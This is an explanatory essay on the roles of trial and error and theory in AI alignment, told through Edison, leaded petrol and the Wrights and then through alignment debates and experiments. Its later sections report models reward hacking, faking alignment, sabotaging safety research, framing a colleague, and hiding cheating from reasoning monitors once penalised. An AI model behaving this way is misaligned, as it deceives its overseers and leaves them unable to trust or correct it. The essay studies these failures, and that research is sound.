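# Edisonian trial and error and first-principles theory in AI alignment

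## How Edison and later inventors combined trial with theory

Edisonian research is systematic trial and error in a field that lacks an adequate theory. A first-principles theory explains how a system works well enough to predict its behaviour in untested conditions. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking, and they disagree about how much they need of each approach. Many current methods came from building, testing and repairing systems. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that human raters approve of. Few alignment researchers call such work Edisonian, a term from the history of technology. They call it iterative design, empirical work or prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems made with today's techniques.

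John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes the iterative design loop, in which people build something, see what goes wrong, fix it, and repeat. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that the loop works well in most technical fields. But he and other advocates of theory worry about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because its worst failures might not show until it was too late to repair them. People on both sides argue from the history of invention, though Edison's own record does not fit the term "Edisonian" well.

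### Edison's lamp

In the popular story, Thomas Edison found the filament for his electric lamp by trying thousands of substances until one glowed without burning up. Nikola Tesla, who went to work for him in 1884, criticised this method in the New York Times in October 1931, just after Edison's death. He said Edison would have looked for a needle in a haystack by examining straw after straw, without reasoning about where it was likely to be, and that he could have avoided 90 percent of the work by using some theory and doing a few calculations first. Tesla Universe reproduces the full interview as *Tesla Says Edison Was an Empiricist*. Tesla did see Edison at close quarters, but only after the lamp was already lighting part of New York.

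Historians who studied the laboratory notebooks found that Edison's searches had a direction, which is why Thomas Hughes preferred the phrase "hunt and try". In Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* he described an inventor who looked for new applications of Faraday's, Joule's and Ohm's laws and designed each part to suit a whole system. Robert Friedel and Paul Israel showed in 1987 how Edison worked out what kind of lamp to look for by analyzing the complete lighting system. When he did try one thing after another, he usually had no theory to use. Michael Gorman and Bernard Carlson made this point in 1990 about the carbon microphone, the part that made Bell's telephone practical. Edison's team tried hundreds of substances for it because no chemist of the time could have worked out which form of carbon would have the right electrical properties.

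Ian Wills (2019), in *Thomas Edison*, argues that trial and error is efficient where no relevant theory exists, and that scientists also use it at the edge of what they know. Edison liked to say that a failed experiment had at least taught him one more thing that wouldn't work. Wills objects that a list of such things, however long, gives no hint of what might work. Edison also learned more from his failures than what wouldn't work. In 1873 his automatic telegraph failed in a demonstration on a long undersea cable, which led him to build a variable resistor out of carbon granules. The resistor failed too, because vibration kept changing its resistance, but a few years later that same effect became the working principle of the microphone.

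Edison applied some theory to the lamp before he had a filament. He wanted customers to be able to switch lamps on and off one at a time, as they did with gas, so he had to wire the lamps in parallel, with each drawing its own current from the mains. The power a lamp uses equals the square of the current times the lamp's resistance, or P = I²R. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes at 10 volts, while one with a resistance of 100 ohms draws 1 ampere at 100 volts. The supply wires waste power by the same rule, I²r, where r is the resistance of the wires. With the same copper wires, the waste is 100r for the first lamp and r for the second, a hundredth as much. Alternatively, Edison could supply the second lamp through wires with a hundredth of the cross-sectional area and waste only as much power as with the first.

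This mattered because the cost of copper had defeated other people. Paul Israel, who directs the Edison Papers project at Rutgers University, writes that Edison was virtually alone in seeing how to distribute current economically. It is less clear when he saw this. According to the Edison Papers, he had settled on high-resistance lamps for parallel circuits by November 1877, and his laboratory certainly understood the saving in copper a year later. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* dates the insight to the end of 1878, when his staff noticed how much current rival systems needed. In either case, he knew roughly what resistance he wanted well before he knew what to make the filament from.

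Edison couldn't solve that second problem from theory, because nobody had a theory that could predict which materials would glow at white heat for hundreds of hours. The search went badly for a year. He started with platinum in September 1878 and announced within days that he had the answer, a regulator that would cut the current before the metal melted. His staff built dozens of regulators, but the lamps flickered, broke, melted or gave too little light. According to Invention & Technology, Edison had made little systematic effort at this stage to study earlier work on incandescent lamps, so Tesla's complaint fits these months fairly well.

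In January 1879 Edison stopped turning out prototypes and began using a microscope to watch what happened to platinum as it heated. He found that air entered the metal's pores, weakened it and made it melt at too low a temperature, according to the Edison Papers' *The Platinum Filament Lamp*. He needed a better vacuum, so he hired a glassblower to help make the pumps. His backers were still uneasy. Grosvenor Lowrey, his lawyer and financial adviser, wrote to him on 25 January that investors had heard he was giving up platinum and were jokingly asking who would buy their stock.

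Edison did not give up on platinum until the autumn. Lamps in a vacuum lasted longer, but high resistance required long spirals of very thin wire, which kept breaking. Platinum also cost too much. Edison sent out 1,400 letters looking for a cheap supply, according to Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023), but found none.

Joseph Swan in England had patented a lamp with a carbonized paper filament in 1860, according to American Heritage's *Edison and His Team Create Light Bulb*, and several inventors had watched carbon burn up in their bulbs. In October 1879 Edison had a vacuum they had lacked, which he had developed for platinum. His assistant Charles Batchelor spent two weeks failing to wind spirals out of lampblack, a fine soot. In the early hours of 22 October, the team tried a straight piece of carbonized cotton thread. According to the Edison Papers, which draw on Batchelor's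 notes, the thread had an initial resistance of 113 ohms and gave about half a candle of light. It burned for thirteen and a half hours. The staff then added battery cells until it shone as brightly as three gas jets, and after another hour the bulb overheated and cracked.

A list from 27 October has twenty materials that Batchelor had carbonized, including woods, papers, cork, coconut hair and fishing line. By mid-November, charred cardboard bent into a horseshoe had worked better than thread. The commercial lamp took another year of research, according to Israel, and Edison rejected more than six thousand plant specimens before settling on bamboo. Electric companies later celebrated 21 October as the day a lamp burned for forty hours, but historians have found no record of that lamp in the laboratory's papers.

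Tesla's 90 percent therefore looks much too high, at least for the lamp. Edison used the theory that existed, which spared him from searching among low-resistance burners, but no theory at the time would have led him straight to bamboo. The trials are also hard to separate from the understanding, since the vacuum came out of an attempt to explain why platinum failed and then made a different material usable. It also helped that the staff could see within hours when a lamp went wrong, and lost only a bulb.

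### Leaded petrol

The inventors of leaded petrol worked in much the same way, and achieved their aim. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Bill Kovarik, 1994) reconstructs the search from the files of Thomas Midgley, the engineer who ran it. Midgley began in 1916 under Charles Kettering, whose laboratory later became the research division of General Motors. He was trying to stop engine knock, a hammering noise that fuel makes when it burns badly under high compression. Nobody knew the cause. Kettering guessed that red fuel might absorb more heat, because he remembered a red flower that bloomed in the snow. The laboratory had no red dye that day, so someone tried iodine, and the knock grew quieter. When the dye arrived, it had no effect, which showed that Kettering's theory was wrong.

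For some years the search continued by trial and error. With two weeks to impress the management, Midgley tried whatever was on the laboratory shelf, and on 30 January 1919 he found that aniline worked, though he doubted that anyone would put up with the smell. In April 1921 he found that selenium and tellurium were more effective, but their smell was even worse. Midgley then turned to a partial periodic table that Robert Wilson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had drawn up. He pasted twenty elements in four groups onto a peg board and marked the anti-knock value of each as he tested it. The pattern in these values led him to the heavier elements of the carbon group, first tin and then lead. On 9 December 1921 a small amount of tetraethyl lead completely stopped the knock in the test engine, and it still worked at about one part in a thousand.

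Hughes also called Midgley's search Edisonian, but it used more theory than the word suggests. The periodic table gave Midgley a pattern to follow, though it didn't explain what caused engine knock. The German chemist Carl Bosch was still unimpressed, and told Kettering that his own researchers would never agree to work that way.

Wills stresses that an inventor's results depend on the criteria he uses to judge success. Midgley's criterion was the noise of a one-cylinder engine. His team also noticed that lead from the additive caked onto the spark plugs and damaged the valves, and they set about fixing these faults. The engine tests did not show its effect on people. During 1922, before any leaded petrol went on sale, four experts wrote to Midgley in alarm. One was Wilson, who had supplied the periodic table. Another, Eric Krause in Germany, called the compound "a creeping and malicious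 poison" and said it had killed a senior scientist at his university. When the US Surgeon General raised the question of public health, Midgley replied that it had received very serious consideration, though nobody had taken any experimental data. He was suffering from lead poisoning that winter. At least fifteen workers died making the additive between 1923 and 1925.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave the most exact warning. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) recounts his prediction in April 1925 that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. A month later he told a federal hearing that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would probably miss the poisoning in a patient who had inhaled the compound. By 1950 the use of leaded petrol was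 nearly universal. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth learned less well in the classroom. The United States had begun to remove lead from petrol by then, but this was because new cars needed catalytic converters from 1975, and lead ruined them. The rapid phase-down on health grounds came in 1986, more than sixty years after the letters to Midgley.

Wentworth counts leaded petrol among his examples against relying on iteration, but most of the failure seems to have come from ignoring what experts already knew, rather than from a lack of theory. Toxicologists knew that lead builds up in the body, and that was enough for Henderson to predict with some accuracy what would happen. The companies also knew of alternatives. Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in October 1921 on a blend with 30 percent alcohol, and he privately advised Navy fliers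 not to trust leaded fuel on a Pacific crossing. Alcohol had drawbacks, including Prohibition and the farmland needed to replace petrol entirely. But Midgley was also counting on three cents a gallon from at least a fifth of the petrol sold in the country.

Defenders of leaded petrol could point to a real gap in knowledge, because nobody knew how much lead from exhaust would do harm. Mielke notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough quantities of lead to find out. The US Bureau of Mines tried to settle the matter by exposing animals to exhaust, under an agreement that gave General Motors the right to approve its reports, and concluded that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard pointed out that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up, as it would in a street. Researchers could repeat such an experiment many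 times and keep getting reassuring results, and they would not see its flaw unless they already knew that the danger came from lead building up.

### The Wright brothers

Orville and Wilbur Wright could not simply build, crash and rebuild, because a pilot testing the steering of an untried powered machine might not survive its first fault. They could not rely on theory either. They started from published tables of aerodynamic data, found that much of the data was wrong, and built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. They also studied birds, flew kites, tested parts separately and spent several seasons on gliders before fitting an engine in 1903. Alignment writers accept this history but draw opposite lessons from it.

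Wentworth holds that the Wright brothers solved the large majority of the problem without building an airplane, and that they worked this way because an airplane nobody could control was too dangerous to learn on. In his reading, they got most of their information from models and did not rely on sound theory or on trial and error with the finished machine. He wants alignment researchers to ask what the kite or the wind tunnel would be for AI.

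The rival reading comes from a long comment on Nate Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), which argues that there is little hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI without a science of artificial minds. The commenter was amused by a version of the story in which the Wrights worked out reliable steering before pursuing performance, told as a lesson for AI developers to do the same. In the commenter's account, the brothers built better and better gliders, and solved the control problem quickly once a glider was good enough to let them work on it. The commenter argues that if a school of "airplane control researchers" had forbidden all work on airplanes until someone solved steering, nobody would have solved it. The comment implies that researchers learn to control capable AI systems by building them.

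The two readings are closer than they sound, because they differ largely over whether a glider counts as an airplane. A glider has wings and steering and carries a pilot, who can die in a crash but usually survives one at low speed over sand. The commenter seems right that the Wrights did not solve control on paper or with kites alone, and Wentworth seems right that they did not solve it on the powered machine. They did their trial and error on gliders, a version of the real thing on which most mistakes were survivable.

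The Wrights' approach worked because what they learned on the small, slow version carried over to the large, fast one. Lift grows roughly in proportion to wing area and to the square of the airspeed, so measurements on a model wing in a tunnel can help predict the lift of a full-sized one. The Wrights had to replace many of the published numbers, but they could keep that rule. Another participant in the discussion under Soares's essay denied that AI developers are in a comparable position. The participant argued that developers have a few rules of thumb, as ancient cooks and physicians did, but that most of these rules are recent and developers cannot yet explain or predict how a particular system does what it does.

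## The argument that trial and error fails for the gravest AI risks

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argues that people trying to reduce the risk of extinction from AI should work mostly on the worlds (possible futures) where iterative design fails. He reasons that if developers can see what is wrong with an AI system and keep working on it, they can probably fix it, or at least avoid making it worse, and humanity probably survives. So if AI does kill everyone, it probably does so in a world where that process broke down.

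### How the loop breaks

Wentworth's readers already knew of two ways trial and error could fail. An AI system's capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers would have to get the design right before they had seen anything like it. Or a system might behave well to deceive its developers, who would then learn little by watching it. Wentworth thinks both are dangerous, but he spends most of the essay on failures he considers more robust, several of which require neither a sudden jump nor deliberate deception.

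One involves a software executive who, worried about bugs, pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach the management dashboard and docks their pay when more do. The developers soon stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and customers have as much trouble as before. The software then gets worse because nobody sees the faults. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. Human raters approve of outputs that look good, so training removes some real faults but also favours those the raters overlook. This can happen even with a weak model, without any intent to deceive. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he knows of no other alignment method that makes problems harder to see.

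One objection is that companies routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that such problems often come out only after a disaster, and that in the twentieth century it was hard for any disaster to kill everyone. His mechanism seems sound, but we can't infer the size of the effect from it. The executive could also check for hidden problems by calling some customers. AI developers can do something similar by keeping some tests out of training, as long as they don't then train the model until it passes those tests too.

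In another example, someone asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and its owner shares the plans online. Nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered truthfully, so the failure involves no deception. No amount of testing how well the generator works would have exposed the problem. Wentworth gives leaded petrol as another example of this kind of failure.

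Asking a model which questions to ask may not help developers. To show why, Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. Trying the recipe himself would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

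Wentworth takes his most fundamental case from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't do this, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Bob's reported satisfaction is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, and clever persuasion would raise it too. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Christiano expects that for a while people will notice gaps between the proxies and what they stand for, and will fix the proxies. He thinks that as the world grows more complicated, these fixes will become too hard for human reasoning and will themselves depend on trial and error, judged by another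 proxy.

Edison's staff never had this problem, since anyone could see whether a lamp was lit. More testing also helps least with this failure, because the tests themselves measure the wrong thing.

### Whether to work where the danger lies

Even if Wentworth is right about where most of the danger lies, it doesn't follow that most of the work should go there. The value of work on one kind of world is roughly the probability of that kind of world, times the risk of catastrophe in it, times the share of that risk the work removes.

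An invented example shows how much depends on the last factor. Suppose iteration works in 80 percent of possible futures, where the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent, and fails in the other 20 percent, where the risk is 50 percent. The total risk is then 0.016 + 0.1 = 0.116, and 86 percent of it lies where iteration fails, much as Wentworth supposes. If researchers can remove half the risk where iteration works, they lower the total risk by 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. If they can remove only a hundredth of the risk where iteration fails, they lower the total by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001, an eighth as much. If they can remove a tenth, they lower it by 0.01, which is slightly more than 0.008. The two kinds of work lower the total risk equally when researchers can remove 8 percent of the risk where iteration fails.

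A commenter made this objection to Wentworth without the numbers, arguing that technical fields have usually advanced through iteration, so it is reasonable to expect other methods to do worse. The commenter also doubted that iteration either works or fails outright, since fields differ in how quickly they get feedback, how good it is, and how many attempts they can make. Researchers can sometimes restate a problem so that they can test more of it. Much of the work on interpretability, the attempt to read what is going on inside a model, has this aim.

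The same calculation can favour Wentworth. It should count only reductions in risk that would not have happened otherwise, and companies already have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers can see. If an additional research group removes only 5 percent of the risk where iteration works, its contribution falls to 0.0008, less than the lowest figure for work on risks where iteration fails. Nobody has measured these shares. Wentworth's advice seems most persuasive for people deciding what to add to the work companies will do anyway, and less persuasive as advice for the whole field.

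The 2 percent may also be too low. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, has compared the easiest version of the problem to building a steam engine. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. But steam engineers could fail and try again. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and pumps like his didn't need brakes. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Brakes are a simple remedy, but an inventor who has to survive the first drive must think of them beforehand. Developers in a hurry could likewise fail at an alignment problem that they would have solved with a few more attempts.

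### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument central to his case for expecting disaster from AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first use of an AI system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. He agrees that developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, and he thinks people would eventually solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. But he argues that a method that worked on a safe system may fail on a dangerous one, because the two differ in ways that matter.

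Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many alignment problems might not appear in safe systems. One problem he expects is that a capable AI will deliberately act more aligned than it is. If this problem arises about midway through the natural order of problems, about half of them will appear only after AI systems have begun to hide things. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but this would be enough only if they predicted all the dangerous ones, succeeded in producing them, and found solutions that still worked on more powerful systems. Yudkowsky makes clear that "half" is only a guess, but the three requirements would apply whatever the true fraction was.

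Nate Soares, also of MIRI, illustrates the difficulty with an analogy in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. A country considering making Bob its dictator might first let him play dictator of his town and watch whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up or take the job away, and Bob knows it. Once he commands the army, he has options he didn't have during the test. A longer trial in the town would still not show the country how Bob will act when nobody can stop him.

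In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks whether there has to be a first critical try. He ties the phrase to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, roughly the ability to take control if they tried. But developers may hand over safety work to AI systems gradually, in which case several moments could count as the critical one.

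Yudkowsky doesn't think gradual change removes the problem. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he points out that German battalions crossed into France one after another in 1940, but France still had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences. He also describes the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to receive software updates by radio on Mars. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to help its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, so they couldn't correct the mistake. An AI developer who plans to repair a powerful system after release would face the same problem if the fault made the system resist repair.

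In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot from them by building small-scale versions of alignment failures and working towards standards of interpretability that they can't yet meet. He worries more that nothing forces companies to solve these problems before they build more powerful AI. He therefore thinks the lack of retries is a much bigger problem for institutions than for the science.

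Yudkowsky denies ever saying that people could get everything right from pure theory. He compares learning from weak AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out if they can be trusted with a billion. One commenter on that essay replied that the two sides mainly disagree about how much of what researchers learn on weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. This seems right, but we can't work out how much from either the loan or the space probe. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the bad update, so a great deal of what NASA learned on Earth must have carried over. Yudkowsky would answer that NASA understood the physics of its probes far better than anyone understands the thinking of an AI model. That is a good reason to expect less to carry over with AI, but we still don't know how much less.

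### Could very careful iteration succeed?

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, discussed this question with Wentworth in October 2025. Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* concerns corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Harms thinks that an attempt to reach a fully corrigible system by iteration would probably fail, and Wentworth is sure that it would.

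Harms imagines an AI system about as capable as a thousand brilliant people working closely together. Its developers have trained it to shut down on request and to report any copy of itself that proposes a scheme. They control the number of running copies, read its written reasoning, set traps for it and employ specialists to examine its internal workings. Their training examples contain mistakes, so the system is only roughly corrigible, and it behaves well mainly in situations that resemble its training. Harms asks whether the developers could improve it step by step from there.

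He sorts the failures Wentworth describes into three groups and guesses the chance that each brings disaster: 25 percent for a jump in capability, 50 percent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3) gives about an 11 percent chance of avoiding all three.

The multiplication assumes, as Harms says, that the three dangers are independent, and they probably aren't. If the individual figures are right, the true chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 30 percent, depending on how the dangers are related. A very careful team would probably do better against all three, and a sudden jump in capability would also make deception harder to catch. Both links make the failures more likely to occur together, which raises the chance of avoiding all of them above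 11 percent. Any danger missing from the list would lower it. Harms offers the figure as thinking out loud, and it shows little more than that someone can take all of Wentworth's failures seriously without concluding that success is impossible.

Harms hopes, among other things, that a roughly corrigible system would search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth replied that training can't select for this directly. It selects for outputs that sound as if they came from an honest search, and faking the search may be easier than doing it. People often do something similar when they settle on an answer and then make up a story about how they reached it.

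Harms answered with an invented dialogue about a teacher who gives a student a cookie for solving an algebra problem. The student might be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but the teacher can look for hidden devices, set harder problems and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test passed is further evidence of understanding. A sceptic in the dialogue objects that tests of ability don't reveal what someone wants. Harms replies with the example of a beaver that builds dams over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, which suggests that it wants to stop the noise. The sceptic points out that the beaver doesn't know anyone is testing it, whereas a capable AI might.

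Wentworth was not persuaded, because he thinks that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand the connection and would often do better to ignore the measurement. He thinks fields that make progress despite such problems have some protection against them, such as customers who can recognise a bad product. Ignoring imperfect measurements goes too far as a general rule, because they can still rule out some explanations, as the algebra teacher does by searching for devices. His objection to Harms's plan is stronger. The developers want to know about the system's thinking but reward its behaviour, so their evidence is weakest when the system performs well without a good motive. How often this happens is a question for experiments on hidden misbehaviour.

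### Making the steps smaller

A good theory would not free developers from relying on something untested either. Soares counts this among his three obstacles, although he strongly favors a science of artificial minds. Researchers might use such a theory to put an AI system into a state that, according to the theory, resembles the one it would be in if it really could betray them. But they could check that resemblance only by giving a system a real opportunity to betray them. Soares compares the position to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The early signs of its limits were slight, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Newton's laws are still accurate enough for engineers to put a satellite into orbit, and for this reason Soares would have people ask as little as possible of the first very powerful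 AI.

By 2026 some alignment writers had concluded that every technical plan for superintelligence, whether based on theory or experiment, has to extrapolate from a world without superintelligence. They want society to reduce how far these plans must extrapolate. Developers would test only models slightly more powerful than the last ones, and ideally wouldn't train a new model until they could show that the current one was adequately aligned and explain why. They would also write down predictions about each new model and track how accurate they were. Governments and companies would strengthen their defences, so that a failure stayed small enough to learn from. On this view, people can partly choose which of Wentworth's worlds they live in, because they can turn a world where iteration fails into one where it works. The obstacle is competition, since a company that waits may fall behind its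 rivals.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed rules that would slow all the leading American companies. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing the risks to keep up. In November, he rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but outlined legislation that includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, which may grow longer, and has postponed training its next model.

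The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects these measures to cause modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimates, all of which have wide uncertainty. The 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Its six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

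*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. In September, Amodei had written of gaining "an extra year or two".

Apart from any effect on when superintelligence arrives, a waiting period would give developers two or three months to find faults in a new model before it could pass them on to its successor. That would help with faults that show up within a few months of testing, but much less with ones that the model could hide or that nobody had thought to look for. The wait would also not limit how much more capable each new model could be than the last. Amodei separately proposes letting the government block models whose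 safety measures have not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

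## What tests on AI models have revealed and missed

A waiting period is useful only if tests on the new model can reveal its faults. Since 2025, researchers have found serious faults, including one they weren't looking for, by training models and seeing what happened.

### Misbehaviour that spread

In February 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers described an experiment in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. Their examples showed an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to do the same. But it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley's team discovered it by accident, according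 to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

In the team's comparisons, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code or presented insecure code as educational. So insecure code alone could not explain the result, and the reason for writing it seemed to matter. The size of the effect varied between models. GPT-4o was among the worst affected, but when a later team repeated the experiment on Olmo-32B, an openly available model, misaligned behaviour rose by only about 4 percentage points.

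A company is unlikely to fill its training data with insecure code, but it could easily reward cheating by mistake. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effects of rewarding cheating. They used coding tasks from the company's real training and made sure the models knew of ways to pass the automatic checks without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to reward hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged safety research. Ordinary RLHF afterwards did not fully fix this, and Dubiński and colleagues note that the model still misbehaved in some contexts.

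The most reliable remedy was a surprising one called inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model kept cheating but did not become misaligned more broadly. One explanation is that a model learns to act like a bad assistant in general when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

Other teams have had mixed success in repeating these results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported on four open models they had trained at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). All four learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but their misalignment beyond cheating was inconsistent. One test offered a trading assistant more influence if it framed a human colleague for breaking the rules. In the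 worst run, the model did so in 71 percent of trials, but it misbehaved in only 3 to 11 percent of trials on the other three tests. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit. Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, found clearer effects with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Their cheating models became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment scores to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha's team suspected that larger models or more varied ways to cheat would produce stronger effects, but had not tested this.

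People had long expected reward hacking, since human institutions have the same problem, but it is hard to find a theory that predicted one narrow fault would spread to many unrelated ones. The explanations came after the discovery, and as late as November 2026 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* described the reason for the spread as still contested. The nearest thing to a prediction comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning and used the recordings to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is useful, but like Midgley's peg board, it does little to explain the results it predicts.

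Jose and Stastny also tried a fix that seemed reasonable in theory, but it failed. If a model behaves better when a prompt tells it that cheating is acceptable, perhaps developers could teach it this belief beforehand, and the belief would survive later training that they didn't control. They wrote about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained the model on them. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and kept this view when challenged in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The same method did work when the researchers used it to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions that the model had not previously associated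 with it. They concluded that the documents could add a new association but could not override the existing one between cheating and being bad. They discovered the failure only by running the later training, because questioning the model about its beliefs would not have revealed it.

### Repairs that hid the fault

Dubiński and colleagues tested three repairs for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three passed the standard tests. The researchers then changed the test questions to resemble the original training data, and much of the misalignment came back.

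One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Another experiment used training data that was 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for answers laid out like code. Even training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones did not entirely remove the misalignment. With inoculation prompting, innocent instructions that resembled the training prompt could bring the bad behaviour back.

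The repairs did often reduce misalignment, even in the contexts that brought it out. Inoculation prompting also left less misalignment when the researchers trained the model on its own outputs, as companies' reinforcement learning usually does. The experiments were small and artificial, but a developer who relied on the standard questions would have declared the models fixed. Dubiński's team found the remaining misalignment because they had an idea of where to look, and knowing what was in the training data let them look there.

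OpenAI's researchers found a different kind of concealment after they had successfully used a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports that the team used GPT-4o to watch for cheating while training what was then the company's most advanced model. Two ways of cheating had spread to nearly all the training tasks. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 percent. The iterative design loop worked as intended here, since the team repaired the tasks and the cheating soon subsided.

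The team then tried to train the cheating out of a less advanced model by penalizing it whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. This model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated a good deal, and the monitor now caught almost none of it, because the model no longer mentioned the cheating in its reasoning. At first the penalty had only helped. The concealment appeared with further training, so a shorter experiment could have led the team to recommend the penalty.

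Baker and colleagues point out that the cheats in this experiment were very simple, and that the monitor saw only the reasoning, not the actions. More complicated cheating may be harder to do without writing anything down. They could measure the concealment only because they had designed the tasks so that a program could detect the cheating independently, a check that most real work lacks.

Google did something similar by accident. Its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent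 more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any product.

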